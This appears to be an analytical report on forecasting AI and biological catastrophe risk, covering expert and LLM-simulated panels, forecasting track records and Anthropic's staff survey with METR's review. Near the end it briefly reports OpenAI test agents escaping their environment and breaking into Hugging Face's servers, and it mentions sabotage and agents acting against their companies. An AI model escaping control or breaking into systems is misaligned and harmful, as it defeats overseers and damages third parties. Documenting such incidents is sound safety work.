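The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters directly about the final harm, rather than about a chain of steps leading to it. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that chance would change if language models reached certain levels of capability on benchmarks.

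The median specialist initially estimated a yearly chance of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models had several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, these amount to chances of about 3% and 14%.

Conditional forecasts like these divide the work by expertise. Machine-learning specialists can forecast when a model will pass the test, evaluators can check whether it has, and biologists can estimate what would follow if it did. Biologists can therefore contribute without having seen an unreleased model, and employees who have seen one can report the test result without estimating the risk of an epidemic.

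If no such epidemic occurs in 2028, we will learn little about whether the biologists are right, because one is very unlikely that year under either forecast. The same problem arose with the worst scenarios on Montserrat. We also can't tell from a single number why the specialists expected a fivefold increase. SaferAI's method would show which steps they thought a model made easier, but it would take much more of their time. An organiser with the resources for both methods should use each to check the other, as with the ice-sheet panels.

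### Language models as panellists

Since human experts are scarce, several groups have tried asking language models instead. SaferAI gave one model five detailed professional profiles. One described the background, outlook and way of working of a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them. The model estimated each probability once under each profile, and the analysts took the simple average.

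Murray and colleagues describe four tests of these simulated experts. The model could distinguish hard Cybench puzzles from easy ones by their descriptions. Its risk estimates rose with puzzle difficulty, and they moved in the right direction when attackers became more skilled or defenders better prepared. In the fourth test, its estimates closely followed those of only one of two human groups. The two groups' estimates must therefore have differed, which suggests that a small panel's estimates depend a good deal on which specialists are chosen.

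When Murray and colleagues gave the simulated experts results from two security benchmarks for the same AI systems, the two sets of estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent but not that they are accurate, since a forecaster who doubled every risk would also be consistent. On one whole risk model, they were substantially more doubtful than the human experts that an AI able to solve all of Cybench would be much use to attackers, and nobody knows which group was right.

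*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) automates the whole Delphi procedure. Five personas of a language model give estimates and reasons, another model instance summarises these anonymously, and the personas estimate again. To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' rates and asked it to estimate the missing one.

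| Benchmark | Average error of two leading models' panels | Error from averaging the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 and 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 4.5 and 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 5.6 and 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

The panels did far better than a plain average. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended, so memory can't explain the results on those two. But the personas' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The test used a single round, so it measured what the models knew, not whether a Delphi exchange improved their answers.

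Lorenz and Fritz then removed evidence to see what the estimates depended on. Without the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates' correlation with the true values on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Guessing near the average would produce a slightly negative correlation, because hiding a strong agent lowers the average of the rest, as with the coin tosses in the dispute over Cooke's method. Nearly all the improvement came from restoring the agents' names. The panels were therefore mostly using general knowledge of which AI systems are strong. That knowledge helps predict a benchmark score, but judging whether a criminal group would succeed with a given system takes a different skill.

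For that kind of judgment, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the simulated panels with human ones. They repeated both SaferAI studies and the 2019 ice-sheet study, and the simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. Agreement with the ice-sheet panel is weaker evidence than the rest, because its results may have been in the models' training data. Any simulated panel that matches a human one also shares its mistakes.

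### The AIRO dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses language models to answer LEAP's questions, as Scalable Delphi does for SaferAI's. Every week, several leading models search the web and submit probabilities with short reasons. The dashboard shows the unweighted median of their forecasts. At its launch in September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

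| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | LEAP experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median was 6%, the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models' forecasts were therefore well above the human experts' forecast, and one was slightly below it.

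The institute's case for trusting AIRO rests largely on the models' accuracy on questions that resolved soon enough to score, where the best models now match superforecasters. None of those questions involves anything like the death of a tenth of humanity. The agreement between the models' and experts' figures for 2030 adds little support, because the models search the web, where LEAP's results are public, and some of the agreement may come from reading the experts' answers.

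AIRO is more useful for tracking changes because a weekly forecast can respond to events that a yearly survey would miss. The institute also asks each model how its forecast would change if AI advanced faster than expected. When the models assumed that AI capability in six months would reach the upper quartile of their own forecasts, their estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. An organiser could ask human experts the same question to see whether they expect as strong a link.

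### Five personas, one model

Personas simulated by one model all draw on the same training data and share the same gaps, and their profiles only change which considerations the model stresses. If their errors correlate at 0.9, then by the formula for dependent experts, five of them are equivalent to 1.1 independent forecasters, and so are a hundred. Their agreement is therefore no sign that they are right, and the spread of their answers reflects the profiles more than the uncertainty in the world.

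Counting personas of one model as separate people can badly distort a small panel's average. Suppose the organiser of the five-person panel adds five such personas, each with a forecast of 20%. The average falls from 36% to 28%, but it would fall only to 33% if the organiser counted the model once. The smaller change seems right, because the model draws on the same material outsiders have read and has no access to company A's test results.

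Using different models gives more variety than giving one model different personas. In Lorenz and Fritz's test on Cybench, two open-weight models (which anyone can download) did as well as the two leading ones, so an organiser could mix models from several companies without losing accuracy. Models trained on much the same text will still share many errors. AIRO's four models came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have a stake in how dangerous AI appears. The organiser can measure how closely errors correlate by giving every model and persona the same test questions. Asking one model the same question five times with no persona is also a useful check. If the answers vary as much as they do with personas, the personas have added only random noise.

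Models can still save human experts much work before the panel meets. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study and found a consistent gap between the simulated and human panels. The written reasons showed that one question was ambiguous about what to assume, and clearer instructions made the estimates agree. An organiser can find these faults in an afternoon by running a draft questionnaire past several models. The models can also fill in all 50 estimates provisionally. A simulation can then show which handful affect the total most, so that the few people who know the subject can spend their month on those.

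## Forecasts of AI progress scored against outcomes

Nobody can yet check the panels' probabilities of catastrophe, but forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked every few months. AI specialists, superforecasters, company leaders and members of the public have made such forecasts since 2022, and their accuracy gives some evidence on whether people who work more closely on AI forecast it better.

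### Specialists and superforecasters since 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters were asked 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

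| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the specialists assigned these results about two and a half times as much probability as the other group did. Specialists had done no better in absolute terms earlier on. In *AI forecasting two years in*, a researcher who had commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores recalls that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that the experts he talked to had also expected lower scores.

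Across all 38 questions, specialists answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. This helps explain why their lead on AI disappeared across the full set of questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median specialist had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when specialists had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

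An organiser who weighted these people by their general forecasting record would therefore give the two groups nearly equal weight on AI, even though the specialists did better on it. How much better is hard to judge, because faster progress in language models lay behind all four AI results, which makes them closer to a single result. Any one of them favours the specialists by a factor of only two to four. If the four were independent, together they would favour the specialists by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios between the columns. The organiser should score AI questions separately from the rest, as the advice on test questions also implies, but these four results justify only a modest departure from equal weights.

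Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference in accuracy between the groups. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The median forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The tournament also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations so far are all close to zero, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would hardly have moved the group's estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending track records to long-range questions an open problem.

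Scores on rare harms can mislead. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says 3% has a slightly better expected Brier score (0.0291) than one who always says zero (0.0300), but the one who says zero will score better in 97 years out of 100, on average. Many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which is partly why the rule of assuming no change did so well.

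### A year of forecasts from people who follow AI

Around the start of 2025, 421 people gave forecasts for the year in a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Most found the survey through the publication's newsletter or X posts. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

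| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark SaferAI used to link capability to risk. Models started the year at 35%. The median forecaster expected a rise of 27 percentage points, but the actual rise was 47. Epoch AI suspects two causes, based on the reasons a few dozen people gave. Some forecasters judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. The second group were partly forecasting disclosure, which an organiser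 can avoid by asking separately what models will be able to do and what companies will report.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. They put the chance of a rise from low to medium at 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both happened. They put the chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at only 30%, and that also happened. Many had argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models would struggle to invent a truly new threat, but they underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

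These questions lie between capability and harm. OpenAI raised the levels because of what its models might enable, so the answer could be yes without anyone being hurt. The survey's respondents were right about benchmarks but made large errors about effects in the world. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their median forecast for the share of Americans who would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

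### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the forecasts of a wider range of people over 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He judges company leaders to have been slightly too optimistic, though what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months, up to three times as long.

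Todd's most striking cases are in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, he had also forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

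Having published research on AI therefore does not guarantee good forecasts about it, even in the researcher's own field. Months before Todd joined LEAP, the AI Digest's respondents, many of them early in their careers, forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Following new results closely may help more than seniority does.

LEAP should allow a cleaner comparison because its groups answer identical questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published accuracy scores by group. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it looks forward to finding out which panellists were most accurate. Even complete scores might show little difference between professions, because *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists,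 economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The median expert did, however, expect much less progress than the leaders of frontier companies did.

Todd's ranking of those leaders is the weakest part of his comparison. He chose which forecasts to include, the groups did not all answer the same questions, and leaders often make loose predictions without probabilities, so he could not score everyone on the same scale. He had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Fast progress supports that view, though he marks several of his own forecasts as too slow.

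Leaders did much worse in a different selection of predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of the "loudest" public predictions, had resolved five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three of the four were predictions for 2025 by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Loud predictions are likely to be extreme, and the tracker gives no credit for late events, while Todd allows for delay. Neither list is enough to judge how accurate leaders are in general.

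*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, is easier to grade because it gave specific numbers with dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both co-wrote the scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario's progress would take 16 to 18 months. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

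### Do optimists only look skilled?

When progress is fast, people who always expect fast progress will score well whether or not they know anything. Suppose AI has an even chance of advancing quickly or slowly over the next two years, and ten questions will all resolve yes if it advances quickly and no if it doesn't. One forecaster gives every question 50%, and an optimist gives every question 90%. If progress is fast, the optimist's Brier score is 0.01 on all ten questions and the other forecaster's is 0.25, so the optimist seems to have won ten times. If progress is slow, the optimist scores 0.81. The optimist's expected score is therefore 0.41, much worse than the other forecaster's 0.25, but nobody would learn this from the ten questions if progress happened to be fast.

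Optimism helped the tournament's specialists forecast AI but hurt their forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture. In a more direct test from Epoch AI, respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. General optimism about AI therefore gave no clear advantage in forecasting 2025 benchmark scores.

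An organiser can reduce the problem by including questions that an optimist is likely to get wrong. Examples from 2025 are questions about software repair, public concern about AI and AI's effects on the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and that none has appeared. The organiser should also give less weight to each question when several depend on the same trend.

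An organiser who adds a trend line to the panel also has to draw it correctly. Todd says one of his mistakes was thinking in percentage points. When scores are low and rise by a constant factor, a move from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a move from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first move as a gain of only two points will expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, not 20%.

### How much insiders' beliefs differ

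An organiser should know whether insiders' beliefs differ from other people's before giving them extra weight. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The paper mostly groups the company staff and policy specialists together as "AI experts". All respondents gave a probability that AI progress by 2030 would be rapid, defined much as in LEAP's survey, and forecast economic growth in that case.

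| Group | Chance of rapid progress, middle half of answers | Yearly growth around 2050 if progress is rapid (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7 to 20% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 5 to 20% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 5 to 15% | 4.0% |
| General public | 5 to 25% | 4.5% |

The AI experts and economists seem to have given almost the same answers about the pace of progress. Answers varied far more within each group than between the two. The AI experts stood out more on the effects of rapid progress. They expected faster growth than anyone else, and they expected 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%.

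This comparison can't show what people who know about important unreleased results believe. The researchers invited randomly chosen research and engineering staff, some from start-ups or companies that only apply frontier models, and few may have seen such a result. Pooling them with policy specialists could also hide a difference. But the comparison suggests that working at an AI company, without having seen such a result, is a poor reason to give someone's forecasts extra weight.

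Karger and colleagues also split the economists' disagreement about growth in 2030 into two parts. Differences over how fast AI would advance accounted for 0.3% of the total variance in the forecasts, and differences over the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1%, or about 98% of the disagreement. Most of the remaining variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. The 98% may be an overestimate, because two people could picture different abilities under the same scenario. Still, a panel that saw every company's test results and agreed completely about capability might disagree about the consequences. These results concern growth and may not apply to harm, and LEAP's experts do think rapid progress would make a catastrophe several times more likely. Even so, an organiser should not expect a forecast of harm to follow from a good forecast of capability.

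### AI forecasters against the best people

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced an ongoing test, with constantly renewed questions, that compares language models with the public and with superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas the test's other questions come from data series such as share prices.

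A LEAP survey published in February 2026 included forecasts of this milestone. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Within five months, AI had roughly matched that score. The closest forecast came from the superforecasters, who are the specialists on this subject.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, quotes panellists who expected an early AI win because of how the test works. For example, the test enters many systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass the mark by luck.

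After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone in that exercise and made few updates, although they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Statisticians also have to adjust for the AI systems answering different questions, and the institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment added that some systems may copy the market prices they are shown. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

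Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about the old baseline is fair, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem by recruiting ten professional forecasters each season. As Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, in early 2026 the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the AI systems, or bots. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the comparison is:

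Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which means that the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability, in relative terms, than the bots did. The bots scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer score is a lead for the professionals of about 0.3%, which is well within chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Good Judgment's reply had cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which the 2026 results no longer support. The best individuals are still hard to beat, since four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer.

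In the same contest, Metaculus forms the bot team from the ten bots that performed best on a separate set of questions, which numbered 198 in the spring. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the selected ten. Giving weight only to the best performers clearly works when members differ greatly in quality and have answered hundreds of test questions. A panel of five busy experts with fifteen test questions provides much less evidence for choosing among them.

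Results from the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly, support the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI came third in the spring of 2026 and that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August. AFP later reported that AI systems finished first and second in the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with the company behind the third-placed bot, regards such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

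All these results come from questions that resolve within months and are mostly unrelated to AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the bots' good record does not extend to AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before OpenAI published its solution to one. A bot that matches superforecasters may also share their tendency to underestimate AI, in which case averaging their forecasts would not correct the error.

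Alexander reports that bots also did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Newer models have probably improved, and the institute is preparing another test, but the specialists he spoke to still thought them worse than top superforecasters. Risk models consist largely of conditional questions, so the bots' scores on elections and petrol prices only weakly support the catastrophe forecasts on the AIRO dashboard. An organiser who wants a bot on a panel should first test it on conditional questions about AI whose answers will soon be known.

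## Forecasts that use AI companies' private information

The people and bots in these contests worked mostly from public evidence. Employees of frontier AI companies also see models, test results and plans that outsiders see later or never. Knowing how far ahead this evidence puts employees would help an organiser decide whether using it is worth the effort.

### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

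In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the safety group Redwood Research, Buck (2026) compares having an employee's normal access at a frontier company with staying outside and owning a crystal ball that shows him what he will know some months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball saw about 2.5 months ahead. The company staff he asked gave a similar figure, but he did not run a proper survey and would like somebody to. Buck regularly talks to company researchers and hears their rumours, so employees' lead over a regulator or a virologist is probably longer.

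Buck thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong, and how managers react to signs of trouble. Knowledge of models' capabilities comes next. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Buck thought competition had since shortened such delays. He considers knowledge of secret algorithms the least valuable, because models that anyone can download are not far behind. Employees also learn little about rival companies, and not everything about their own. He guesses that being a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

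Buck's figure measures usefulness for safety work, not forecasting accuracy, but we can roughly estimate how such a lead would affect a forecast. Suppose outsiders give a capability a 36% chance of appearing before a deadline, as the five-person panel did, and its chance of appearing is the same each month until it does. An insider can see whether it will appear in the next 2.5 months.

| Time to the deadline | Chance that the insider sees it coming | Insider's forecast otherwise | Improvement in expected Brier score |
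|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31% | 7% | 80% |
| 1 year | 9% | 30% | 17% |
| 10 years | 1% | 35% | 2% |

Insiders are therefore worth a lot of trouble on questions about the next few months, and much less on questions about the next decade. (The table ignores any hints they get about later progress, so it somewhat understates their advantage.)

Buck expected the lead to shrink at first, as competition forced quicker releases. It could grow again if one company's AI sped up the company's research so much that it could stay ahead without releasing its best models. By late 2026 the lead seems to have grown, but for a different reason. Mills's sources describe unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that are far more powerful than the public ones, and say the companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model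 2"* (2026) had reported in August that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a model it did not plan to release. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than its previous big jump.

Such a model may never be released, so a lead in months no longer describes the gap well. Outsiders do learn something, because both companies have published mathematics by unreleased models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't measure the gap. Still, 2.5 months now looks too short as an estimate of insiders' lead in knowledge of capabilities, at least at these two companies.

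### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is an unusually detailed example of a company using inside knowledge to judge risk. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research and development as "very low". Such AI could upset the balance of power between countries or, if it had dangerous goals of its own, cause disasters itself. Anthropic concentrated on AI research, the field it knows best, and treated it as an early sign of what might happen in other fields.

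Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, had already passed most of the automated tests that the company used to rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, described in the model's *System Card* (2026). It asked them whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, allowing for better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks).

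| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five people in the last two rows, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

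The company called the case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. On one programming task, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result, so better tools might have brought out abilities that staff had not seen. Staff estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

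### What an outside reviewer found

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the risk report with access to unpublished material, including the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not agree that Anthropic had shown this. METR relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated much of any dangerous field. With only the risk report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

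METR's most damaging criticism concerned the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all sixteen people had believed the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. A 40% chance would hardly support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

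METR also found that the figure of 0 of 16 was wrong. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly re-answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. Readers of the public documents could not have discovered this error.

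The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title referred to the safety level at issue, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated the wording, the small sample and the selective follow-up as minor problems. It considered two gaps in the argument more serious. Anthropic had not shown that danger would appear in AI research before it appeared in fields such as biology. AI might also greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

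METR wrote a second version of its review, assuming that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and correct a smaller omission. METR kept its other criticisms in that version.

### The survey as an elicitation

It was sensible to check whether people had read the question differently, which is partly what discussion in the IDEA protocol is for. But Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied high risk. Suppose four of sixteen people truly believe that a model could replace a researcher and the other twelve don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. Six people then say yes, three of them by mistake, and one person says no by mistake. Questioning only the six corrects the three mistaken yeses but not the mistaken no, so the final count is three instead of four. Anthropic could have clarified the wording for all sixteen people and then collected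 a second private answer from each.

Anthropic also knew who had given each answer, which a Delphi panel is designed to prevent. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but people may feel pressure when their employer asks them, even politely, to explain an inconvenient answer.

Sixteen colleagues also provide far less information than sixteen independent experts. If their errors correlated at 0.39, the average in Cooke's 40 panels, they would be only about as informative as 2.3 independent experts. The true correlation may well have been higher, because these people shared an employer, a model and a set of internal tools. A larger sample from the same company, which METR recommended, would barely reduce these shared errors. Adding a few outside evaluators who had used the model would help more.

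The sixteen people surveyed were judging their own employer's product. Answering yes had little direct consequence in this case, because Anthropic had decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model whether or not it crossed the threshold. That decision was good for the survey as well as for safety, since people have less reason to distort their answers when little depends on them.

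Anthropic reports no test questions, although its internal tasks were ideal material for them. It could have asked the same people what share of a set of these tasks Opus 4.6 would finish unaided, then run the tasks to see whose impressions deserved weight. METR's own trials with programmers led it to doubt that staff are well calibrated about AI's effect on their work, and it is especially doubtful about people who have spent little time with a model.

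### From sixteen people to one

In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and this time did not follow up on their answers. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of qualifying within three months. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying dialogue would have lowered these numbers. Together, the five made up 28% of respondents, close to the 31% who gave such answers about Opus 4.6 before the follow-up, even though Anthropic judged the new model's gains to be above its previous trend. The gains may not have brought the model any closer to doing a researcher's job, or the survey may have failed to detect the change because the question was coarse and was put to a different small group.

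Anthropic now relied mainly on the qualitative judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer rather than on the survey. The officer oversees the company's safety policy and had talked to employees and observed their work. Anthropic admits that for this judgment it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", and it published examples of the model's mistakes to convey the intuition behind it. The officer may well know more than the 18 staff, but one person's opinion can't show how much informed people disagree, and outsiders can't examine the impressions it rests on. Outsiders could at least score the judgment for accuracy if the officer stated it as a probability with a date.

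Anthropic's August risk report used a broader threshold, AI progress at twice its pace before AI sped it up. According to SiliconANGLE, the company concluded that it had not reached this point but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not. Outside review would have been more useful in August than in February because Anthropic was less sure of its answer.

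### Ways to use secrets without publishing them

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. A regulator or organiser who wants forecasts based on it has at least four options, and each requires outsiders to trust somebody.

| Method | Whom outsiders must trust | How to check accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside reviewers | The reviewers' independence, and the company to show them what matters | Have reviewers forecast internal results before seeing them |
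| Confidential reports to a regulator | The company's authors, and officials competent to judge their work | Require dated probabilities and score them |
| Internal market | The referee who settles bets, and managers not to punish traders | Compare prices with internal results |
| Sealed AI forecasters | The agency that runs them, the models themselves, and the company's records | Score many forecasts of frequent events |

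### Outside reviewers

METR's discovery of the missing answer shows what a cleared reviewer can add. The terms of the review were less reassuring, because a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. The review ran from 6 March to 27 April, and by the time it ended, Anthropic had a stronger model that the review did not cover.

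METR had better terms for a pilot study it began in February 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read unpublished evidence on whether AI agents might act against the companies that use them. The companies decided which secrets METR could disclose but, according to METR, had no editorial control. METR also stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can't verify this, but they can hold METR accountable for the statement. METR (2026) adds that one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. This gave the researcher a view close to an employee's, without an employee's stake in the company.

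Reviewers who need a company to invite them back may still soften their criticism. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewers and guaranteeing their access. It should also ask them for numerical probabilities. METR and Anthropic agree that one risk is "very low", but one could mean 1% and the other 1 in 100,000 without either noticing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate and made Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, METR's technical contact. About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues on its safety team, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

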